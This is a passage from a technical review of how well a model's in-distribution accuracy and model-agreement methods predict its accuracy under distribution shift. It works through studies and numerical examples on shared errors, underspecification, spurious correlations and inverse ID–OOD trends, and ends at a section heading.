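A developer can also combine models that had different pretraining. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, and both their accuracies and their agreements fell on a shared line. This was somewhat surprising because differences in pretraining data had moved image models off the line. The team suspects that the language models' pretraining datasets were more alike than the image models'. The approach failed without fine-tuning. Zero-shot checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B showed only a weak linear relation in both score and agreement.

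### What theory says about slope and intercept

Nobody has proved that agreement on the line holds for deep networks. Lee and colleagues studied it in random-feature regression, where Tripuraneni and colleagues had derived an exact linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution error. Lee and colleagues measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and separately analyzed models that differ in their random features, their training examples, or both.

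Whether OOD disagreement is linear in ID disagreement depends on what the two models share and on whether they have more features than training examples. When it is linear, the slope is the same as for error, as Baek's team observed, but the intercepts can differ. With ridge regularization, the relation is only approximately linear.

The standard split of squared error into bias and variance helps explain how the intercepts can differ. Variance is how much a model's predictions change with the random choices made in training. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over those choices, so all the models share it. The expected squared difference between the predictions of two independently trained models is twice the variance, so it doesn't depend on bias.

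For example, suppose there is no label noise, and widening a model lowers its variance from 0.3 to 0.1 on ID data and from 0.6 to 0.2 on OOD data, while its squared bias stays at 0.1 on ID data and 0.5 on OOD data.

| Measure | Model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Narrow | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Error | Wide | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Disagreement | Narrow | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Disagreement | Wide | 0.2 | 0.4 |

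Both lines have a slope of 2, but the intercept is 0.3 for error and zero for disagreement. The disagreement line predicts an OOD error of 0.8 from the narrow model's ID error of 0.4, but the actual error is 1.1. The difference of 0.3 comes from bias, which is larger on the OOD data than the disagreement line accounts for.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17 were broadly consistent with their theory, even though real images don't meet its assumptions. But the theory doesn't explain the more useful part of Baek's finding, that deep networks often have matching intercepts as well as matching slopes.

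### When models share an error

In classification, the equivalent of bias is a mistake that many models make in the same way. For example, a hospital's scanner might leave a mark on 10% of its images that leads every model to the same wrong diagnosis, while on the other 90% the models do as well as they do on ID data. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the models in each pair are equally accurate and that their agreement on ID data equals their accuracy.

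| ID accuracy and agreement | OOD agreement | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 54% |
| 70% | 73% | 63% |
| 80% | 82% | 72% |
| 90% | 91% | 81% |

The mark raises agreement between the models and lowers their accuracy. The agreements still lie almost perfectly on a line on the probit scale, with an R² above 0.999, so they pass ALine's check. ALine-S then estimates accuracies close to the figures in the middle column, which are 10 points too high. ALine-D does no better, because it adjusts only for a gap between agreement and accuracy that already exists on ID data, and so cannot correct for a shared mistake that appears only with the shift.

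The same problem occurred with the fine-tuned copies that differed only in data order or data subset. Their agreement was strongly linear, but ALine-D's errors on CIFAR-10-C were about two and a half times as large as with random heads. The check measures how closely the agreement points fit a line, so it doesn't detect these errors, which come from the line having the wrong slope or intercept.

Different language models also share many wrong answers, so the problem isn't limited to copies of one model. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on a synthetic task when the inputs were far from the training data. This is only one task, and the study didn't fit agreement lines, but it shows that combining several networks doesn't guarantee low confidence when they are wrong.

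#### Failures that the check does catch

The check is more useful when the agreements are scattered. Saxena and colleagues required the agreement line to have an R² of at least 0.95 and reported the shifts that failed this test separately. The table shows some shifts that passed and some that failed, again with errors as a percentage of the true score.

| OOD data | Agreement R² | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC |
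|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Above 0.95 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| SQuAD to Reddit | Above 0.95 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 19.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | Above 0.95 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| FMoW | Above 0.95 | 14.3% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 65.6% | 56.7% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 74.2% | 71.8% | 16.0% |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22.1% | 25.3% | 37.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10.1% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

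Most of the very large errors are on shifts that fail the test, so the test prevents some bad estimates. But R² isn't a reliable guide to the size of the error. Camelyon17's agreement line has the lowest R² in the table, yet ALine-S is more accurate there than on ImageNetV2, which passes the test.

These results also weaken Baek's finding that ALine remains the better method when there is no tight line. ATC had a lower error than both versions of ALine on ten of the 12 shifts that failed the test, often by a wide margin. It was almost level with ALine-S on Camelyon17 and clearly worse on iWildCam. A developer whose agreement line is loose would probably do better with ATC, although ATC's errors on several of these shifts are also too large to be useful.

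An agreement line close to the diagonal can also be a warning, because shared errors keep OOD agreement high, but a harmless shift has the same effect. When Saxena and colleagues moved language models from SQuAD to new Wikipedia articles, scores barely fell, so an agreement line near the diagonal was correct. Labeling a small OOD sample is a more direct test. If a model gets 80% of 200 labeled examples right, the 95% confidence interval is about ±5.5 points, narrow enough to detect the 10-point error in the scanner example.

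### Newer estimators

One way to address shared errors is to compare a model with one trained on very different data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, note that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong, and use a foundation model such as CLIP as an outside reference. Their method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's confidence to match the tested model's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about each image. The estimated accuracy is the share of images on which the tested model's prediction is close enough to this average, with the cutoff chosen using labeled ID data.

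Across 18 test sets, FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points with CLIP as the reference, and the next best method, the confidence-based COTT, had 6.72. With SigLIP, another image-text model, as the reference, FRAP's error rose to 7.32. That increase of 0.79 points is larger than FRAP's 0.19-point lead over COTT. The reference model can also share the tested model's mistakes, and a developer without labels can't tell whether it does. The comparison included a simpler method based on disagreement but not ALine.

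*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy using only one model. It works with logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. This conversion discards some information, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA learns a set of reference points, called anchors, from labeled ID data. When a prediction's logits point in a similar direction to an anchor, that anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that the prediction is correct. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over the unlabeled OOD data.

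Liu and colleagues didn't test ALine either, but both they and Baek's team tested ATC on three of the same shifts. ATC's errors were similar in the two studies, so ALSA and ALine can be roughly compared. ALSA has two versions, which differ in how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance. The errors are in percentage points.

| OOD data | ALine-D | ATC, Baek and colleagues | ATC, Liu and colleagues | ALSA, Gaussian | ALSA, exponential |
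|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 2.83 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 4.59 | 4.19 | 0.61 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 3.22 | 4.07 |

Neither ALSA nor ATC is clearly better on these shifts. The exponential version of ALSA has by far the lowest error on CIFAR-10.2 but the highest on the other two. A developer couldn't know which version to choose without OOD labels. ALSA's advantage over ATC is clearer on larger shifts. On MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, its error is about 3 points, compared with 13.6 for ATC. On Office-31, a set of object photographs from three sources, it is about 8 points, compared with 41.6.

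ALSA has no equivalent of the check on the agreement line. It learns from ID data which logits go with correct answers, so a shift that produces confident mistakes can distort its estimates, much as shared errors distort ALine's.

Some applications need only a ranking of models, which is easier to get than an accurate estimate. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a pretrained network for classifying white blood cells when the imaging conditions change. It measures regret, which is how far the chosen network falls short of the best one. Choosing by ID accuracy gave a regret of 0.235, while two methods based on agreement gave 0.051. The correlation with the true OOD score was only 0.27 for ID accuracy, compared with 0.88 for both agreement methods. Agreement can therefore help rank models even where ID accuracy predicts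 little.

Choosing the network with the best prediction entropy (a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are) was even simpler and found the best network, with zero regret. These results are for test sets with equal numbers of each cell type. The entropy method consistently failed when the proportions were skewed, as they are in real blood samples. The study didn't test the agreement methods on skewed test sets.

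## Shifts where the trend is weak, bent or absent

As with blood-cell images, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, the clearest exception to the line in the 2021 survey by Miller and colleagues. Models detect tumors in patches of lymph-node tissue, and the OOD patches come from an unseen hospital with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%.

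### Follow-up tests on Camelyon17

One possible cause of the scatter was chance differences between training runs. The team trained each model ten times with different random seeds and averaged the accuracies, which cuts the variance due to the seed to a tenth. If seeds had caused most of the scatter, R² would have risen sharply, but it hardly changed. The table shows this result and those of the other tests.

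| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped early using ID data | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped early using other OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random color changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the trend. R² was low for the pretrained models, but it also depends on the range of accuracies, so pretraining didn't necessarily add scatter. The trend was much tighter when training stopped at peak accuracy on held-out ID data, but the team couldn't explain why. On CIFAR-10, early stopping only moved models along the line.

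Random color changes during training, designed to mimic differences between hospitals, had the largest effect. They raised average OOD accuracy considerably, and much of the remaining scatter came from the seed, since averaging over seeds raised R² from 0.77 to 0.95. But these models all had high ID accuracy, so the result may not hold for weaker ones. A developer also has to know how hospitals differ before choosing such changes.

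Repetition in the test data may also weaken the trend. Patches from one slide show the same section of lymph node, and all the OOD test patches come from ten slides. *Accuracy on the line* simulated this repetition with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, making altered copies of a small set of images from each class until each test set had 10,000 images. R² was 0.66 with very few originals per class and 0.94 with a hundred or more. Repetition in the training set had much less effect, with an R² of 0.89 for only two originals per class.

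A repetitive test set adds scatter because each model's score depends on how it happens to do on a few images. If the same images were hard for every model, the whole line would move down instead. The simulation shows that repetition can add scatter, but the team didn't test whether it does so on Camelyon17. The OOD data also come from only one hospital, so the plot can't show whether a model that fails there would fail at others.

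Several synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10, including Gaussian noise, also lack a precise linear trend. Many of the same corruptions gave a more linear trend for ImageNet models, so the type of corruption alone doesn't determine whether the trend is linear.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

These exceptions come from a small number of datasets. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tested for the linear trend in many more. It grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks, each with a shared set of labels. Training on one dataset and testing on another from the same task gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data.

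The team fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They varied the learning rate, the training time and how they altered the training images. They also varied whether they fine-tuned the whole network or only its final layer, and whether they used the full dataset, 100 images per class or 10.

They describe four typical patterns. The last column gives the most natural reading of each.

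| Pattern | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Varies | Rises with ID accuracy | Features that help on the ID data also help on the OOD data |
| Vertical line | Nearly equal, usually close to 100% | Varies widely | The ID data don't determine which features a model relies on |
| Flat line | Varies | Close to zero | What models learn from the ID data doesn't carry over |
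| No clear trend | Varies | Varies | OOD accuracy depends mostly on something other than ID accuracy |

An R² near zero can come from a flat line or a shapeless cloud. On a flat line, OOD accuracy is easy to predict because every model does about equally badly. In a cloud, some models may do well, but a developer can't use ID accuracy to tell which ones.

A cloud of points can also contain several lines, each from a different group of models. On iWildCam, models with different pretraining fell on separate lines. Wenzel's networks differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and plotting each group separately would show whether separate lines explain some of the clouds.

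Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the rising line is not the typical case. Their results are good evidence that earlier surveys made the line look more general than it is, but they don't reliably show how often new shifts will follow it. Pairs within a task share datasets, and a single task with ten datasets provides 90 pairs, so a few tasks can dominate the count.

*Accuracy on the Line* found no shift where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, so it still recommends choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy. Other researchers have found such shifts, including on Camelyon17. On the paper's own data, the advice does no systematic harm, but it helps little where models with nearly the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy, or where the two accuracies show no clear relationship.

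They then compared ID accuracy with other measures, such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and accuracy on synthetically corrupted images. Of the measures that need only ID data, ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, and the others added little to it. Average accuracy on the task's other OOD datasets was a better predictor and added information beyond ID accuracy. A developer who can label data from even one other hospital or camera should therefore learn more from testing on that data than from more tests on ID data.

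A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many measurements, found one factor that contributed strongly to error rates on both ID and OOD data and another that appeared almost only in the OOD measures. The second factor contributed almost nothing to errors on corrupted images. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to synthetic corruptions only weakly predicts robustness to natural shifts.

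### Underspecification and the vertical line

Wenzel and colleagues interpret the vertical line as underspecification. The training data and objective do not determine which of several solutions with equal ID accuracy a model learns, so OOD accuracy varies.

Suppose that cell shape and stain tint each identify tumors with 95% accuracy in the training hospitals. In a new hospital, shape still gives 95% accuracy, but tint gives only 50%. Standard training doesn't reward using shape over tint, since both work equally well on ID data. Small differences in architecture or random seed may determine which clue a model uses, so models with the same ID accuracy can range from 50% to 95% accuracy in the new hospital.

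This would explain why color changes during training helped on Camelyon17, since they make tint a less reliable clue than shape. However, Miller and colleagues didn't test which features their models used. In their Gaussian theory, a random shift affects nearly all linear classifiers in the same way. On Camelyon17, the shift changes a feature that some models rely on and others don't.

A vertical line can also come from an ID test that is too easy to separate good models from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this explanation. They argue that if an easy test were hiding differences in quality, the same architectures should do best on every OOD dataset, but the order of the models looked largely random from one dataset pair to another. This rules out a single hidden ranking of the architectures, though a harder ID test might still show which models had learned a particular task better.

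Sampling error adds to the problem when accuracy is near 100%. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 test images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. On the probit scale, that is almost half a unit, about the same distance as from 50% to 68%. A real line with a slope near 1 could therefore look vertical when OOD accuracies differ by 10 or 15 points, but not when they range from 50% to 95%.

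An early version of iWildCam shows how the choice of ID test images can produce a vertical line. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, and version 1.0 randomly divided photographs from the training cameras between the training and ID test sets. Some ID test photographs therefore showed the same animal, seconds apart, as photographs in the training set. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores. Version 2.0 still used unseen cameras for the OOD test but split the ID photographs by date, and the pretrained models then followed a line with an R² of 0.88. The two experiments also differed in image resolution and some training settings, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the change.

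### The knee in ImageNet-A

On ImageNet-A, the trend is precise but bends sharply. The dataset contains labeled photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, taken from Flickr and other sites and selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on these images against accuracy on the same 200 classes of ImageNet. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance, 0.5%, on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

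The filter itself can produce such a knee. Suppose a ResNet-50 correctly classifies 80% of a large pool of photographs, and the new test set consists of the 20% it gets wrong. Suppose also that each stronger model correctly classifies every photograph that a weaker one does.

| Accuracy on the whole pool | Accuracy on the filtered test |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0% |
| 80% (ResNet-50) | 0% |
| 84% | 20% |
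| 88% | 40% |
| 92% | 60% |

The model with 84% accuracy gets an extra 4% of the pool right, which is a fifth of the filtered images. Above the knee, each extra point of accuracy on the pool adds five points on the filtered test, and a filtering model with fewer errors would make the slope steeper. Real models' errors overlap less perfectly than this, but Mania and Sra found that weaker ImageNet models are rarely right where stronger ones are wrong.

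The position of the knee depends on which model did the filtering. A single line through all the points would make models just above the knee look exceptionally robust, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of it. They also question whether this kind of filtering makes a test hard for later models. SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning about text, went through similar filtering. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

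### A curve between majority and minority groups

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found a smoother bend with a different cause. They studied subpopulation shifts, in which the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. If the training data are 90% majority group and 10% minority group, and the OOD data have equal shares, then

$$\text{acc}_{ID} = 0.9\,\text{acc}_{maj} + 0.1\,\text{acc}_{min}, \qquad \text{acc}_{OOD} = 0.5\,\text{acc}_{maj} + 0.5\,\text{acc}_{min}.$$

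Plotted against majority accuracy, minority accuracy followed a curve that sags below a straight line, which the team calls a "moon shape". If the relationship were linear, OOD accuracy would be linear in ID accuracy too. The made-up numbers below show how the curve bends the usual plot of OOD against ID accuracy.

| Model | Majority | Minority | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 77.0% | 65.0% |
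| B | 90% | 45% | 85.5% | 67.5% |
| C | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% |

From A to B, ID accuracy rises by 8.5 points and OOD accuracy by only 2.5. From B to C, ID accuracy rises by 7 points and OOD accuracy by 15. ID accuracy rises between A and B even though accuracy on the minority group falls, because that group makes up just a tenth of the ID data. Liang and colleagues found ranges like the one from A to B in real data, where models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

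Models don't have to fall on the curve. Choosing at random between A and C for each image, with C used 55% of the time, would match B's ID accuracy and give about 75% OOD accuracy, 7 points more than B. But the trained models' accuracies were far from those of such mixtures.

#### The role of spurious correlation

The team trained 500 models on each of six datasets, one for each combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In three of the datasets, the label correlates with a spurious feature. For example, 88% of the cats in one training set are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors. The other three datasets have a rarer group but no such correlation. One has a training set of 67% photographs and 33% cartoons, with the same mix of objects in each.

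The relation curved much more in the three datasets with a spurious correlation, and it stayed curved on the probit scale. In the other three, the probit transform made the relation linear, so the finding doesn't contradict accuracy on the line for shifts that only change how common a group is.

These six datasets differ in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. Models had to distinguish things that move by air (airplanes and birds) from things that move on land (cars and horses). The spurious feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 per class, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The sets differed only in how the vehicles and animals were divided between the two classes.

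Suppose a training set has 5,000 air images and 5,000 land images, and 6,000 of the 10,000 show vehicles while the rest show animals. If there is no correlation between air or land and vehicle or animal, the set has 3,000 airplanes, 3,000 cars, 2,000 birds and 2,000 horses. A set with 4,500 airplanes, 500 birds, 1,500 cars and 3,500 horses has the same totals, but 90% of its air images show vehicles, compared with 30% of its land images. The team compared four training sets with increasingly strong correlations, using the same test data throughout, and found that the trend bent more as the correlation grew.

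This is strong evidence that spurious correlation bends the curve, because dataset size and the balance of classes and groups stayed fixed. The moon shape also appeared in models trained from scratch, in models all trained for the same length of time, and with three methods designed to handle distribution shift. It appeared with three groups of equal size too, so it doesn't require a rare group.

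The team's theory is less convincing. It gives the difference in accuracy between the two groups as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}0)}\;|\pi_1 - \pi_0|\;|\text{TPR} - \text{TNR}|.$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $Z$ is the group, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the majority group's shares of the two classes, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on them. In the second training set above, the shares are 0.9 and 0.3, so a model with 90% accuracy on one class and 80% on the other would have a gap of $1.04 \times 0.6 \times 10 \approx 6.25$ points.

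The derivation assumes that images of a given class look the same in both groups. Indoor and outdoor cats would then be indistinguishable, and a model couldn't use the background. The formula therefore describes a gap caused by the groups' different mixes of classes, not by reliance on a spurious feature.

#### Agreement overestimates accuracy

Liang and colleagues also tested whether agreement between models could replace labels on these shifts. Agreement and accuracy followed almost the same curve when there was no spurious correlation. When there was one, the agreement curve was also moon-shaped but lay above the accuracy curve, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement would be too high. The team attributes this gap to models making the same mistakes because they rely on the same spurious feature, as in the earlier scanner example.

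### A high R² from collapsed models

A plot can also have a high R² without any useful trend. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou et al., 2025) found this with models that use census data to predict whether a working adult in the United States earned more than $50,000 in 2018. The models were trained on data from California, and the OOD data came from four other states and Puerto Rico.

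The team trained classifiers both on the original table and on text embeddings. They made the embeddings by turning each row into a sentence and using a language model to convert it into a list of 4,096 numbers. Many classifiers trained on the embeddings collapsed, meaning they gave every person the same answer. For one training method, 125 of 203 configurations collapsed completely or almost completely on both the California and Puerto Rico data.

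A classifier that always answers "under $50,000" is right for 62.0% of people in the California test set and 89.4% in the Puerto Rico one. All the collapsed classifiers are therefore at nearly the same point on the plot. The R² was much higher than for classifiers trained on the original table, although the classifiers that hadn't collapsed were far from forming a line.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. In it, 125 models all score 62% in California and 89% in Puerto Rico. The other 78 models, which work, average 80% in California and 79% in Puerto Rico, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points and no correlation between the two accuracies. The best-fit line slopes downward from the 125 identical points to the middle of the other 78, with an R² of about 0.78. It doesn't help predict which of those 78 will do best in Puerto Rico.

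Measuring accuracy makes the problem worse here because collapsed models score well on the OOD data. A well-tuned neural network trained on one set of embeddings had 90.1% accuracy in Puerto Rico, less than a point above a model that always gives the same answer. Macro F1 separates the two better, at 57% for the tuned network and 47% for the constant answer. But the collapsed models still share one point on an F1 plot, so Mattioli and colleagues found misleading correlations there too.

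A valid line can disappear when the form of the data changes. In the shift between California and Arizona, neural networks trained on the original table followed a valid line, but those trained on embeddings did not. Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that adapting a model to unlabeled test data strengthens the line, but three of the adaptation methods the team tried did not strengthen it here. These results show that such failures can happen, but the study covers only one prediction task, so it can't establish how common they are.

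*ODP-Bench* found a similar effect from a few very inaccurate models. A high R² is therefore only a reason to look at the fitted points. If many of them coincide, a developer should count how often each model gives each answer, remove the collapsed models and fit the line again. Accuracy alone can't identify the collapsed models, because some working classifiers in the census study also had accuracies close to the share of the most common answer.

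## Cases where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy

When ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy tends to pick one of the models that do worst on the shifted data. This is worse for a developer than no correlation, where the same choice does no harm on average.

Higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy when a spurious feature predicts one class in the training data and the opposite class after the shift. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels. In the ID photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. In the OOD photographs, 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on ID data and 5% of the time on OOD data. A model that uses only the animal's shape has the same accuracy on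 both. The table shows models that classify some photographs by background and the rest by shape.

| Share judged by background | ID, shape 80% reliable | OOD, shape 80% reliable | ID, shape 90% reliable | OOD, shape 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| 40% | 86% | 50% | 92% | 56% |
| 60% | 89% | 35% | 93% | 39% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

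If models recognize shapes equally well and differ only in how much they use the background, ID accuracy rises down the table while OOD accuracy falls. When shape is 80% reliable, each one-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a five-point drop in OOD accuracy. If all models instead use the background for 20% of photographs and differ in how well they recognize shapes, both accuracies rise together, from 83% ID and 65% OOD to 91% and 73%. The same shift can therefore produce a rising or a falling trend, depending on how the models in the plot differ.

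For the trend to be negative, using the background must also raise ID accuracy. If shape were 97% reliable, judging photographs by background instead would lower both ID and OOD accuracy, so the trend would be positive. Real models can combine clues, so the background might still help them with photographs where the shape is unclear.

### Retraining the last layer on Camelyon17

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for real data on which out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Their main experiment used the Camelyon17 tumor images. They took ten DenseNet-121 convolutional networks, which Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last linear layer of each from random starting weights. They used ten seeds for each network and trained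 for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers with standard training.

They then repeated the retraining with a method that makes classifiers differ. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the list of features that the fixed network computes for image $x$, and $g_i(h)$ is the score that copy $i$ gives to its chosen class. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how much each feature affects that score. For a linear layer, the gradient is the layer's weights for the chosen class. The second term is large when two copies weight the features alike, so minimizing it pushes the copies toward different features. This method produced 24,000 more classifiers.

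Among the classifiers with standard training, OOD accuracy depended heavily on which of the ten networks they used. The OOD axis runs from 45% to 70% in one network's plot and from 65% to 90% in another's. Within a network, the seed for the last layer made little difference, but when the number of passes varied, OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose in nearly all cases.

The diversified classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracies and made the falling trend obvious. They also showed a rising trend at lower ID accuracy, so OOD accuracy seemed to increase with ID accuracy up to a peak and then decrease, although this pattern wasn't clear for every network.

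### A linear model of the trade-off

Teney and colleagues also show how a trade-off arises in linear regression. They divide the input into invariant features, whose relation to the target $y$ never changes, and spurious ones:

$$y = \theta^\top x_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y\mathbf{1} + \alpha^{e} \circ \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}.$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the weights of the invariant features, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Each spurious feature is a copy of the target with added noise. The vector $\alpha^e$ sets the amount of noise in each copy, and this amount differs between ID and OOD data. Under mild assumptions, adding a spurious feature to the regression provably lowers ID loss, and provably raises OOD loss if the amount of noise changes enough.

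An example with one invariant and one spurious feature shows what "enough" means. Let $\theta = 1$, let $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$ have variance 1, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 on ID data and 2 on OOD data. Suppose a model predicts $x_{\text{inv}} + w(x_{\text{spu}} - x_{\text{inv}})$, where $w$ is its reliance on the spurious feature. Its expected squared error is then $(1-w)^2 + \alpha^2 w^2$.

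| Reliance $w$ | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Standard training on plenty of ID data would choose $w = 0.8$, which has the lowest ID loss. The theorem compares this model with the one that ignores the spurious feature. In this example, the trained model has the higher OOD loss whenever the OOD noise variance is above 1.5. The noise variance on ID data is 0.25.

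The rows in between match the pattern on Camelyon17. Up to $w = 0.2$, relying more on the spurious feature raises accuracy on both distributions, and beyond that it raises only ID accuracy. Unlike the background in the cow example, the feature never points to the wrong answer on average. It only becomes much noisier, so ID and OOD accuracy can be inversely correlated even when the feature's relationship to the label doesn't completely reverse.

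Unlike in cases of underspecification, standard training here favors the solution that does worse on OOD data.

### Five further datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the test on five other datasets, without the diversity method. They used standard training and several common variations, such as rebalancing the classes or blending pairs of training examples. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the accuracies after every pass through the data.

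| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort paper abstracts into 172 categories | Accuracy on another time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two types of bird apart | Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Recognize toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst combination of topic and label | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal when only a final layer was trained |
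| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Accuracy on another time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient returns to hospital | Ranking of patients from another time period | Mostly positive |

They count the first four as showing inverse patterns to different extents. Only the first two show a clear trade-off throughout, so "four out of five" overstates how uniform the effect is. Waterbirds is also an artificial dataset, designed to have misleading backgrounds.

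Some of the trade-off between training methods is intentional. Rebalancing groups gives up some accuracy on common groups to improve accuracy on rare ones, which would lower the average ID score and raise the worst-group score. But rebalancing can't explain the trade-offs within a single method. On WildTime-arXiv, for example, the number of training passes that gave the best ID accuracy often didn't give the best OOD accuracy.

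Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns in earlier papers that hadn't always emphasized them. In a study by Gokhale and colleagues, three language-inference benchmarks with severe shifts had an inverse pattern, while question-answering tests with milder shifts had a positive one. Plots by Ramé and colleagues showed bell-shaped curves. These examples make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Camelyon17, but they can't show how common it is, because Teney and colleagues were looking for them.

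### Did earlier surveys sample models that were too alike?

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier surveys missed inverse correlations in popular datasets because their models were too similar. Researchers usually compared different architectures, which can learn much the same features, and often trained each one for a fixed time. They also plotted all the models together, and large differences between networks can hide a smaller trend within each one.

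To demonstrate this, the team replotted its own Camelyon17 results, keeping only the classifiers with standard training and ten passes through the data, and putting all ten networks on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported for other datasets. So a survey of this kind could have overlooked an inverse correlation. The replot doesn't establish that earlier work with vertical lines did overlook one, because underspecification also produces a vertical line.

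Biased sampling is a weaker explanation for the shifts where models fall close to a line. On CIFAR-10, models stayed close to a rising line even when Miller and colleagues varied training time and other settings, so biased sampling by architecture or training time can't explain that result. Teney's team also expects a close positive correlation on mild shifts such as ImageNetV2.

In Teney and colleagues' enlarged plots for a second OOD test set, the classifiers with standard training span only about two percentage points of ID accuracy within each network, and a similar range of OOD accuracy. A trend this small is convincing mainly because it recurred across networks. The results for each network also aren't independent, since the classifiers share its fixed features.

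The wider trend depends on the diversified classifiers, some of which had much lower ID accuracy than standard ones. The team chose the number of copies and the strength of the diversity term to get a wide range of ID accuracies. Few developers would use a tumor detector with 80% ID accuracy when ordinary training gives about 97%. These classifiers show that the same features allow different trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy, but they provide little evidence about the models a developer would normally compare.

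Reviewers also objected that earlier papers had never claimed the positive correlation was universal. Teney and colleagues replied that later work assumes it is anyway. Their evidence is enough for this narrower point, since a single real counterexample shows that the assumption needs checking.

### What this means for choosing a model

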